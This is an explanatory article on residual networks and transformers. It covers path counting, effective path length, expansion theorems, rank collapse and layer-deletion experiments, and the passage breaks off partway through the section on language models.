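# Effective path length and the view of residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths

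## Residual networks, paths and path length

A residual network is a neural network in which each block adds the result of its computation to its input instead of replacing the input. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the design for image recognition in 2015, and nearly every large language model now uses some version of it. Each block offers two routes, one through its computation and one around it, so a network with many blocks contains an enormous number of routes from input to output, some short and some long. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) argued that such a network behaves like a collection of fairly shallow networks, and that its longest routes contribute almost nothing during training. Effective path length is the length of the routes that do contribute. If they were right, a network with a hundred layers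 may carry out far fewer than a hundred steps in sequence.

### From plain layers to residual blocks

A neural network represents its input, such as the pixels of an image, as a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector from the previous one, using weights learned in training. Training uses the loss, a number that measures the network's error, and the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input. Three layers in a row compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), and the third layer receives only the output of the second.

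Beyond a certain depth, extra layers make plain networks worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain classifiers of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network had a higher test error, 28.54% against 27.94%. It also had a higher training error, which rules out overfitting. The deeper network would have matched the shallower one if it had contained the same layers plus extra ones that passed their input along unchanged, but training did not find this solution.

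The remedy was to make "pass the input along" the starting point. A residual block computes

y = x + f(x)

where x is the input and f(x) is a learned update. The route that carries x around the update is the skip connection. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push f towards zero. With skip connections and no additional weights, the 34-layer network reached 25.03% error, now well below the 27.88% of its 18-layer counterpart.

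The update is a short stack of layers, usually two or three, so layers and blocks are different units. A 110-layer network used throughout this literature has 54 blocks of two layers each, plus one layer at each end.

In the 2015 design, an operation after each addition set negative numbers to zero, so x did not pass through entirely unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved that operation inside the update. The output of the last block is then exactly the original input plus the sum of all the updates, whereas a plain network would have a chain of multiplications. Small departures from this form harmed training, which failed when the same group halved the signal on every skip connection of the 110-layer network and left the updates alone. The few blocks that shrink the image as it moves through the network (two in the networks for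 small images) still need something other than an exact copy on the skip connection.

### The residual stream in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use the same addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the version now in general use, which engineers call pre-normalisation. The model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector called its embedding. Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at every position in the text. The attention sublayer gathers information from that position and earlier ones and adds its result. The second sublayer, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and adds its own. With N for a normalisation step that rescales a vector to a standard size, the layer computes

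m = x + Attention(N(x))

y = m + MLP(N(m))

Normalisation applies only to the copy that enters each sublayer. Early transformers normalised after each sublayer instead, which altered the running sum itself.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any point in the model, it consists of the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added at that position. They say that layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens, and a final step converts these scores into probabilities.

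Since the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding, one from each attention sublayer and one from each MLP. Most models normalise the stream once more before the unembedding, so the contributions share a scale factor that depends on all of them. The embedding's contribution is the direct path, which goes through no layers. It can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, and Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

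Papers differ on what counts as one block. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, treat a whole layer as a single update, while *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) counts the attention and MLP sublayers separately. A 32-layer model has 32 blocks by the first convention and 64 by the second, which doubles its average path length.

Some recent models have also stopped simply summing layer outputs. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that adding every output with the same fixed weight makes the stream grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. They instead give each layer a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. Kimi (2026) built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on this scheme. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream and mixes its parts through a learned matrix at each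 step. Such models still have short and long paths, but skipping a block no longer leaves the signal unchanged, so findings about ordinary residual networks may not fully apply to them.

### Unraveling a three-block network

Take a network of three residual blocks with input y₀ and output y₃. Block by block, it computes

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Substituting the second line into the third removes y₂:

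y₃ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

Substituting the first line removes y₁ and leaves an expression in the input alone:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

This is the unraveled view of Veit and colleagues, which changes only the notation. Drawn as a diagram, the expression is a tree in which y₀ appears eight times. Each appearance is the start of one path, and at every block the path either goes through the update or skips it. The length of a path is the number of updates it goes through.

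| Path length | Updates on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (the direct path) | 1 |
| 1 | f₁; f₂; f₃ | 3 |
| 2 | f₁ and f₂; f₁ and f₃; f₂ and f₃ | 3 |
| 3 | f₁, f₂ and f₃ | 1 |

At its top level, the long expression is the input plus three updates. This sum is exact and has four terms, or n + 1 for a network of n blocks. It gives no information about path length, because the input to the last update already includes the results of the earlier ones. Only the full tree shows that f₃ might act mainly on y₀, or mainly on the result of applying f₂ to the output of f₁.

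Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so a residual network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, while a plain network of the same depth has one, of length n. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives the number of paths of length k as n!/(k!(n−k)!), which is the number of ways to choose k of the n blocks. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, and for large n they cluster tightly around n/2.

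The 54-block network has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 18 quadrillion. Their mean length is 27, and over 95% of them have a length between 19 and 35. Only one goes through every block. A typical path therefore passes through only about half of the network's nominal depth, a result that follows from counting paths and requires no measurement.

### Effective path length

The binomial distribution of path lengths depends only on how the blocks are connected, not on what they compute. If every update in the 54-block network were zero, the network would still have 2⁵⁴ paths with the same distribution of lengths, but only the direct path would carry any signal. Finding out which lengths matter therefore requires weighting each length by what its paths contribute.

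A network with three blocks has 1, 3, 3 and 1 paths of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the average length is 1.5. If, as a hypothetical example, each update on a path cut the path's contribution to a tenth, the total weights at those lengths would be 1, 0.3, 0.03 and 0.001, and the weighted average length would be about 0.27. If the updates amplified the signal instead, the average would rise. The architecture does not determine which of these happens in a trained network.

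Effective path length is the range or average of path lengths after weighting each path by its contribution. The definition must also specify whether that contribution is to the gradient that reaches the early blocks in training, the network's output, or the loss. Veit and colleagues define "effective paths" by their contribution to the gradient, and they report that in the 54-block network these paths are much shorter than the average length of 27.

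### Why the paths do not simply add up

When the updates are linear, the tree is a sum of eight separate small networks, one for each path. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a simplified transformer with two attention layers, each reduced to multiplication by a fixed matrix. Its output is exactly the sum of four terms: one for the direct path, one for each layer alone, and one for the two layers in succession.

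Real updates are nonlinear, so the output is generally not a sum of contributions from separate paths. Suppose an update is f(x) = max(0, x − 1), which is zero until its input exceeds 1. If the stream holds 0.6 and an earlier block has added another 0.6, the update gives f(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.2. If the two amounts had gone through the update separately and the results had been added afterwards, the total would have been f(0.6) + f(0.6) = 0. The 0.2 can't be assigned to either path because it depends on both amounts entering the block together. The tree remains exact, since it keeps the addition inside the function, but it can't be split into eight separate terms that sum to the output.

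One can still write the output as a sum, but its terms no longer correspond to running the blocks on a path one after another. Dherin and Munn (2025) derive such an expansion in *On residual network depth*. In its terms for pairs of blocks, the later block is replaced by a linear approximation, given by its derivative, which acts on the earlier block's output. In the example just given, the derivative at 0.6 is zero, so such a term would also miss the 0.2.

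Gradients do split exactly into a sum over paths. The Jacobian of the first update, J₁, is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the update's input changes its output. J₂ and J₃ are the Jacobians of the second and third updates. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the three-block network is (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁), where the identity matrix I represents the skip connection. Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each path. The terms are not independent, because each J depends on the full input to its block, which includes every earlier update.

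The word "ensemble" applies only loosely to these paths. In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, usually trained separately, whose predictions are averaged. The paths of a residual network are trained together and share weights. For example, f₃ lies on four of the eight paths above, so any change to it alters all four. The paths also interact wherever they meet at a nonlinear block. Dherin and Munn call the analogy "not exact" because of the shared weights, and Veit and colleagues themselves say that residual networks are not strict ensembles. Veit and colleagues based the comparison on behaviour, reporting that a residual network gets worse gradually as blocks are removed, as an ensemble does when it loses members.

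### The puzzle that began the debate

By 2016, extremely deep residual networks could be trained. In 2015, He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network to less than 0.1% training error with "no optimization difficulty", although it did worse on test images than their 110-layer network (7.93% error against 6.43%). With a cleaner block, they reduced test error to 4.62% in 2016 using a 1,001-layer network. Veit and colleagues then found that they could delete almost any single block from a trained residual network without noticeable harm, while deleting any one layer from a plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. This suggested that the residual network was not using its depth as a chain in which each step needs the one before, since removing a link should break such a chain.

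The proposed answer was that "short paths do the work". This can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The claim that a residual network relies mainly on short paths can be about training, meaning that most of the gradient that reaches the early blocks arrives by short paths. It can also be about the trained network's output, which can be tested by checking whether predictions survive when only short paths remain. One version can be true without the other, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. For example, a block that outputs 1 when its input exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero nearly everywhere, so no gradient passes through it, but the prediction may depend entirely on which value it outputs.

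The remaining reading is about dependence between layers. Kim and Lim compare whether a later layer writes the same update with and without an earlier layer's action. If it does, the two layers are only placed in sequence. In the numerical example above, the later block writes 0.2 when the earlier one is present and nothing when it is absent, so the dependence is total. But this establishes only a chain of two blocks. Every layer in a network could depend on its immediate neighbour without any part of the prediction needing twenty layers in succession, and tests on pairs of layers cannot determine whether any part does.

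## Mathematical expansions: how much weight each path length gets

One way to weight path lengths by their contribution is to write the network's output as a sum in which each term corresponds to one path length. For a simple enough network, this sum is exact and fits on one line.

### A network with one number per block

Suppose the residual stream is a single number and every block's update multiplies it by the same constant a. Each block then computes y = x + ax = (1 + a)x, and n blocks together multiply the input by (1 + a)ⁿ. Expanding the power gives one term for each path length k:

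(1 + a)ⁿ = 1 + na + C(n,2)a² + … + aⁿ

Here C(n,k) is the number of paths of length k, and each of them contributes aᵏ. If a is positive, the share of the output that comes from paths of length k is

C(n,k)aᵏ / (1 + a)ⁿ

These shares follow a binomial distribution, as the plain counts do, but with success probability a/(1 + a) instead of one half. The mean path length is na/(1 + a).

With 54 blocks and a = 0.26, the mean path length is about 11, and the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 5 to 17. A single path of length 11 contributes less than a millionth of the input, but the roughly 96 billion paths of that length together supply 13% of the output. The direct path is far stronger than any one of these, but because there is only one, it supplies just one part in 263,000 of the output.

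| a | Mean path length | Two standard deviations either side | Output divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1 to 9 | 172 |
| 0.26 | 11.1 | 5 to 17 | 263,000 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 11 to 25 | 3.2 billion |
| 1 | 27 | 20 to 34 | 18 quadrillion |
| 2 | 36 | 29 to 43 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |

At a = 1, the weighted average path length equals the unweighted average, which is half the depth. It exceeds half the depth only if updates are larger than their inputs. For a fixed a, the mean length is proportional to depth. A network of 108 blocks with a = 0.26 has a mean length of 22, so its paths are "relatively shallow" only as a fraction of the depth, and the mean length has no fixed upper limit as depth grows.

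Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, found the same fraction in a more elaborate model, a fully connected residual network. In their model, the dominant path length is β/(1 + β) of the depth, where β depends on the scale of the weights. With a common choice of random starting weights, β is the probability that a unit is active, so the dominant length is less than half the depth, and a third of it if half the units are active. Multiplying all the weights by one factor can change the dominant length to any value.

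Littwin and Wolf argue that training moves it upwards by increasing the scale parameters in the network's normalisation layers. They observed this increase in a 10-layer network trained to distinguish 50 clusters of random points. Their derivation relies on simplifications that real networks violate, such as treating the on-off states of units as independent coin flips. The experiment tracked the scale parameters, not the contributions of paths. It supports the direction of the change but gives no estimate of its size in a real image classifier.

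Real updates are also matrices, which can rotate a signal or oppose it. In the scalar case, an update opposes the signal when a is negative. With a = −0.5, the output of 54 blocks is practically zero, but the terms alternate in sign and their magnitudes add up to over 3 billion. The largest terms belong to paths of about length 18, and nearly everything they contribute cancels, so a path length's "share of the output" has no clear meaning.

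### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn extend the expansion to arbitrary smooth updates. They give each update a multiplier λ, so that a block turns z into z + λF(z). Starting from an embedding z, a stack of n blocks then produces

R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³)

The first sum runs over all blocks, and the double sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. F′ⱼ(z) is the Jacobian of block j's update at z, and O(λ³) stands for all terms with three or more factors of λ.

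Two blocks are enough to show where the terms come from. The first block outputs z + λF₁(z), and the second turns this into

z + λF₁(z) + λF₂(z + λF₁(z))

If λ is small, the input to F₂ is close to z, so a Taylor expansion around z gives F₂(z + λF₁(z)) = F₂(z) + λF′₂(z)F₁(z) + O(λ²). Substituting this produces the formula for n = 2. Each further block adds a first-order term of its own and a second-order term for every earlier block.

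The zero-order term is the direct path. The first-order terms apply each block to the original embedding, as if the other blocks did not exist. The second-order terms estimate how much the earlier block in each pair changes the later block's update.

This response, F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z), differs from the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)), in which block j would receive only block i's update. Suppose z = 1, F₁(z) = z, F₂(z) = z² and λ = 0.1. The first block outputs 1.1, and the second outputs 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.21 = 1.221. The theorem's second-order term is 2 × 0.01, so the expansion gives 1.22. Using the composition would replace the factor of 2 with 1 and give 1.21.

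The remaining 0.001 is a third-order term, although no path through two blocks has length three. It comes from the curvature of F₂ and contains F₁ twice. From the third order on, a term's power of λ can therefore exceed the number of blocks it involves, which is why Dherin and Munn give C(n,k) only as a lower bound on the number of terms of order k.

### What scaling the updates does

A network of 100 blocks has 100 first-order terms, 4,950 second-order terms and at least 161,700 third-order terms. Dherin and Munn argue that this growth makes the output of deep networks explode unless something limits it. With λ = 1/n, the first-order sum becomes an average over blocks, and the sum at order k shrinks roughly as 1/k!. With λ = 1/√n, the sum at order k behaves like n^(k/2)/k!, which for 100 blocks rises until about the tenth order.

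These estimates assume that all terms of an order point in the same direction. Independent random vectors partly cancel, so the sum of N such vectors of length 1 has a length of only about √N. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) applies this random-walk estimate to networks before training, when the weights are still random. The following figures for 100 blocks show that the assumption makes a large difference. They are calculated with C(n,k) terms at order k, each of size 1 before scaling.

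| Order | Terms | Aligned, λ = 1/n | Aligned, λ = 1/√n | Independent, λ = 1/n | Independent, λ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.16 | 162 | 0.0004 | 0.4 |

If the updates are independent, scaling them by 1/n leaves almost only the direct path, while scaling by 1/√n keeps compositions of two or three blocks large enough to matter. If the updates are aligned, the higher-order terms can grow much larger than the direct path under 1/√n scaling.

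Dherin and Munn trained networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 convolutional blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard size across a batch of training examples. The table gives their test accuracy.

| Updates | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
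| Unscaled, no normalisation | 85.2% | failed | failed |
| Scaled by 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| Scaled by 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Both scalings make normalisation unnecessary for training, but 1/n scaling loses nearly seven points of accuracy at 1,000 blocks. Dherin and Munn suggest that it suppresses the higher-order terms too much, which would mean that compositions of blocks help accuracy. But the multiplier also changes how fast each block learns, so the gap may have other causes.

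Normalised networks shrink their updates without an explicit multiplier. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated the effect for random weights. Each normalised update adds about 1 to the stream's variance, which reaches about ℓ at block ℓ, so the normalisation step there divides its input by about √ℓ. The update then supplies only about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the block's output variance, so most blocks in a deep network barely change their input. Without normalisation, each update has as much variance as its input, so the stream's variance doubles at every block.

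To test this explanation, De and Smith removed normalisation and multiplied each update by a learned number. When this number started at 1/√d, with d the number of blocks, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers both reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10, against 94.7% and 94.6% with batch normalisation. When it started at 1, neither depth trained. They also tried dividing each block's output by √2, which stops the stream from growing but leaves the update as large as the skipped signal. The 100-layer network reached only 88.9%, and the 1,000-layer network failed. An exploding output therefore can't be the only reason deep unscaled networks fail. The size of the update relative to the stream also matters, and in the scalar model this ratio sets path length.

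De and Smith note that Veit and colleagues observed short paths but did not identify their cause. This shrinkage would explain them. But the calculation covers only the start of training. Networks whose multipliers began at zero, so that every block was initially skipped, still reached 94.2% and 94.3%. Training must have given those networks' longer paths some weight, but the calculation can't show how much.

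Everett split the input-to-output Jacobian of a 48-block network exactly by path length and measured how much each length contributed. The network had random weights and used normalised MLP blocks without attention. With unscaled updates, the largest contribution came from paths of length three, far below 24, the most common path length. With updates scaled by 1/√L or 1/L, where L is the number of blocks, the largest contribution came from the direct path. Everett notes that many frontier models, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models, do not scale their updates, and takes this as a sign that stronger updates may have practical benefits.

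The exponent also matters when training transformers at different depths. *MuCon* (2026) explains that independent updates of similar size have a total variance of L × λ², which stays constant if λ = 1/√L. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) reports that this scaling gives a stable limit as depth goes to infinity, while unscaled updates diverge.

*Don't be lazy* (2025) nevertheless argues for 1/L scaling. For L layers to change the output by a fixed amount during training, each has to contribute a change of about 1/L. If the multiplier is L^(−α), the update before scaling has to change by about L^(α−1), and so do the weights. The part of a layer's contribution that is linear in the weight change then has size 1/L. The nonlinear part depends on the square of the weight change and has size L^(α−2). The two parts shrink at the same rate only when α = 1.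 With 1/√L scaling, which gives long paths more weight before training, the nonlinear part shrinks faster as depth increases, so each layer's contribution can become nearly linear in its weight change.

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2-style transformers that favours 1/L. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths under a 1/L-type scheme but drifted under a 1/√L-type scheme. This is direct evidence about how easily training settings carry over from shallow to deep models, but only indirect evidence about path length.

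### Jet expansions

The Residual Expansion Theorem expands every block around the embedding. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) allows expansions around other points. A Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point, its centre, by a polynomial built from the function's value and derivatives there. A jet is an operation that takes a function and a centre and returns this polynomial, cut off at some order. The centre can be a function of the input, such as the embedding of the current token or the output of block one. One expansion then covers every possible input, whereas an ordinary Taylor series has a fixed numerical centre.

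Jets can also use several centres at once. When a block receives a sum x₁ + x₂, Chen and colleagues replace f(x₁ + x₂) by a weighted average of the expansions around x₁ and x₂, with weights that add up to 1. Whatever this misses goes into a remainder. In a two-block network at order zero, the second update becomes

f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) = w₁f₂(y₀) + w₂f₂(f₁(y₀)) + remainder

The second block now acts on the first block's output alone, unlike in the Residual Expansion Theorem. Repeating the step at each of the L blocks gives 2ᴸ separate paths, plus a remainder.

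The logit lens, an existing tool, is a special case of jet expansion. It applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, to find which token the model would predict if it stopped there. A zeroth-order jet is the function's value at the centre, so expanding the output step at order zero around the intermediate stream gives exactly the logit lens. Higher orders add corrections from derivatives. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the logit lens works poorly, Chen and colleagues found the higher-order versions easier to interpret.

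Short jet paths also yield n-gram statistics, which are scores for which token follows a given token or pair of tokens. A path that skips all attention sublayers depends only on the current token, so one can evaluate it for the entire vocabulary without running the model on any text. A path through one attention head also depends on an earlier token, so it gives three-token patterns. In the language model OLMo-7B, a path through one MLP raised the scores of "-ing" endings, and a path through one first-layer head linked "for" and "use" to "purposes".

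Chen and colleagues checked some of these roles by removing components. Removing one MLP in Llama-2-7B lowered the logits for "-ing" and "-ity" by 9.69 and 11.93, while removing the attention heads lowered logits by only 0.0001 to 0.157. The short paths through those heads contain recognisable patterns, but the model can produce them almost as well without the heads, perhaps because other components do the same job.

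A comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version points to another limit of short paths. Training on human feedback reduced the model's score on ToxiGen, a test for toxic output, from 21.25 to 0. The total weight of toxic two-token patterns in the short paths barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training hid the model's toxic knowledge without removing it. If so, most of the change in behaviour came from outside the paths they measured.

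The reliability of such findings depends on the size of the remainder. The remainder is zero in linear networks, but in general it does not shrink to zero as the order rises, because splitting a sum between several centres causes an error that more derivatives can't remove. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to rewrite a network, not to approximate it.

They report that for several GPT models, the logits of an expansion point in nearly the same direction as the model's own, with an average cosine similarity close to 1 over 100 sentences. These expansions used the residual stream or the updates from the full network as centres, which already contained the effects of all earlier layers. The high similarity is therefore not evidence that short paths alone can reproduce a prediction.

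### Paths through attention heads

An attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel, which makes it possible to trace paths more finely. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token. Apart from constant terms, head h computes

P_h X W_h

P_h contains the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 in each row, so multiplying by it replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. W_h then transforms each vector separately. A sequence of heads in successive layers multiplies X on the left by each head's P in turn and on the right by each head's W. The network's output is the sum of these products over all possible sequences.

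Without skip connections, L layers of H heads have Hᴸ paths, all of length L. With skip connections, there are

C(L,l) × Hˡ

paths of length l, because a path chooses which l layers to go through and then one of H heads in each. This changes the typical length considerably. In a network of 12 layers with 12 heads each, the average path has length 11, and 38% of all paths go through every layer. Counting whole layers in the same network would give an average of 6.

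The sum is exact, but its paths depend on one another because each P depends on the full stream that enters its layer. For example, a path of length one through a head in layer ten uses attention weights that depend on the nine layers before it, so a short path can contain the results of much longer computations.

### Rank collapse

Dong and colleagues used this decomposition to study what happens to long paths. They measured how far the token vectors differ from one another by subtracting from X the single row that best fits all of them. What remains, res(X), is zero when every token has the same vector. The matrix then has rank one, which means that all its rows lie along a single direction. For a network of L attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, they proved that

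‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d)^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) × ‖res(X)‖^(3ᴸ)

where β is a bound on the size of the weights and d is the size of the vectors that heads compare. If the weights and the initial differences are small enough, the differences between tokens shrink doubly exponentially with depth.

Averaging alone would bring the vectors closer together, but more slowly. The extra speed comes from the attention weights, which depend only on the differences between tokens, through a product in which those differences appear twice. If the tokens differ by a small amount r, their attention patterns differ by about r². Each token then takes almost the same average as its neighbours, and the results differ by about r² × r = r³. If we ignore constants, differences of 0.1 become 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three.

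Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The token vectors quickly became nearly identical in all three. Removing the connections also gave the MLPs inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the test can't show how a network trained without skip connections would behave. Dong and colleagues had argued that layer normalisation does nothing to counter the collapse, but *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes later work in which attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to the maximum.

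Dong and colleagues infer from the theorem that attention networks with skip connections "heavily rely on short paths", since long paths should lose the differences between tokens. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) gives the intuition that each skipped layer removes one averaging matrix from the product. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, whose proof assumes that every layer receives only the previous attention layer's output. With skip connections, each head computes its attention weights from a stream in which the tokens still differ, so the step from r to r³ no longer applies along a long path. Repeated averaging may still erase differences, but at a slower rate that the theorem doesn't give.

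A term can also lose rank without losing influence. If its rows are identical, it adds the same vector at every position, which can still change the predictions. There are also many long paths, and the bound doesn't usefully limit their total if the weights are large. The inference needs direct evidence, which Dong and colleagues sought by testing the accuracy of isolated paths.

Their guarantee for networks with skip connections is weak. It shows that infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse, and their example sets the attention updates to zero, which leaves only the direct path. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) gave a more general guarantee by adding an adjustable strength to the skip connection. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes the protection from skip connections as typical but not unconditional, and cites work in which a network also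 needs large weights. A network can keep its tokens distinct by changing them very little, so the absence of collapse doesn't show that its layers build on one another.

Everett finds a related trade-off in MLP blocks before training. The Jacobian along a long path loses rank with every block the path goes through. Shrinking the blocks' updates preserves rank because more of the signal bypasses the blocks, but it may also make the network behave more like a collection of single layers.

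### Convergence and thresholds

An expansion is most informative when each term is smaller than the one before, because the first few terms then describe the network well. In the scalar model, this holds from the start only if na is less than 1, which for 54 blocks means updates below about 2% of their input. At a = 0.26, the terms grow up to length 11, and the zero-, first- and second-order terms together make up only 0.04% of the output, although the effective path length is about a fifth of the depth. A second-order formula can therefore miss almost all of the output of a network that is "relatively shallow" in the sense of Veit and colleagues.

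The scalar sum at least ends after n + 1 terms. With nonlinear updates the series can go on forever, and at λ = 1 it may not converge. Normalisation supplies an example. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and earlier blocks have added a vector of length t at right angles to it. After normalisation, the component along the embedding is proportional to 1/√(1 + t²). Expanded around the embedding alone, this becomes

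1 − t²/2 + 3t⁴/8 − 5t⁶/16 + …

which converges only if the added vector is no longer than the embedding. At t = 2 the terms are 1, −2, 6, −20 and so on, while the true value is 0.45. By the estimate of De and Smith, the accumulated updates in a normalised network outgrow the original input after the first block or so, even before training. In such networks, an expansion around the embedding can produce huge high-order terms that reflect a poor choice of centre and not a long computation.

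Thresholds cause the opposite error. When two amounts of 0.6 arrive together, the update max(0, x − 1) outputs 0.2. The second-order term misses this output, and higher orders don't help, because every derivative at 0.6 is zero. A jet expansion centred on the two amounts therefore leaves the whole 0.2 in the remainder. Expanding around 1.2, the block's actual input, gives a derivative of 1 and makes the output depend on both amounts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their expansions are not unique, and in this example the choice of centre alone determines whether the later block appears to use the earlier one.

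## Deleting and reordering layers in trained networks

In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted a block from trained image classifiers, ran the remaining network, and measured its accuracy. Unlike an expansion, this experiment requires no choice of centre. Researchers have since repeated it on many language models.

### Deletions and swaps in image classifiers

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, using standard training that did not prepare it for missing blocks. They then deleted one block at a time by removing its update and keeping its skip connection, so that the block passed on its input unchanged. For comparison, they deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections. They gave all its layers 128 channels so that the layers on either side of a deleted one would still fit together.

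Deleting any single layer reduced the VGG network to chance performance, but the residual network got noticeably worse only when it lost one of its few downsampling blocks, which shrink the image. Removing one of these raised the error modestly, even though the skip connection still shrank the image. A 200-layer network with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, gave comparable results, but its downsampling blocks tended to matter more.

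A residual network can tolerate deletions without having been trained with them. Training with stochastic depth, which skips a random set of blocks at each step, made a network only slightly more tolerant than ordinary training did, and the gain seemed to come only from the downsampling blocks.

The group also deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rate was about 6% for the intact network and around 20% with ten blocks missing. With twenty missing, performance dropped severely. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, which is why they compare the network to an ensemble.

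In a third experiment, they swapped random pairs of blocks of the same size, excluding downsampling blocks. They measured how far the order had changed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the original order and −1 for a complete reversal. The error again rose smoothly as the order changed more, even though some blocks received inputs unlike any in training.

Swapping and deleting test different things. For two neighbouring linear blocks, the original order gives

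(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

and the swapped order gives I + J₁ + J₂ + J₁J₂. Only the term that goes through both blocks changes. In the 54-block network, swapping two neighbours alters about 4% of the paths of length 11, while deleting one block removes 20% of them. With nonlinear updates, the other terms shift as well, because each block receives a different input. Even so, a swap mainly tests whether the order of two blocks matters, and a deletion tests whether the network needs the block at all.

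### Counting the surviving paths

A path of length x survives the deletion of d blocks only if all x of its blocks are among the n − d that remain. The surviving fraction is therefore

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For paths of length 5 after ten deletions from 54 blocks, this is (44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40)/(54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50), or 34%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
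|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0000003% |

Veit and colleagues used this formula to explain their accuracy curve. Their gradient measurements indicated that the important paths are 5 to 17 blocks long. Deletions mostly destroy longer paths, so many of the important paths remain after ten deletions, when performance has dropped "only slightly".

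The figures fit this account only loosely. The error rate more than triples, from 6% to 20%, but the network still classifies about four in five images correctly after losing 92% of its paths of length 11. Judging the damage by the share of surviving paths would therefore overstate it.

The number of surviving paths is also a poor guide to the damage. About 7.7 billion paths of length 11 remain after ten deletions, and 286 million remain after twenty. If the paths were independent ensemble members, 286 million would work as well as 7.7 billion, and twenty deletions should do no harm. The severe drop in performance at twenty shows that they aren't independent. They are all built from the same 54 blocks, so losing ten blocks is more like losing ten members of a 54-member ensemble than losing billions of separate models.

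The formula also counts a path as surviving if its blocks are still there, even if they now compute something different. Each block after a deleted one receives a stream that lacks the deleted update, so its own update may change too. The smooth rise in error is good evidence that the network degrades gradually, but the path counts don't explain it.

### Skipping and swapping layers in language models

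*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), an early report of the single-deletion experiment in transformers, found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

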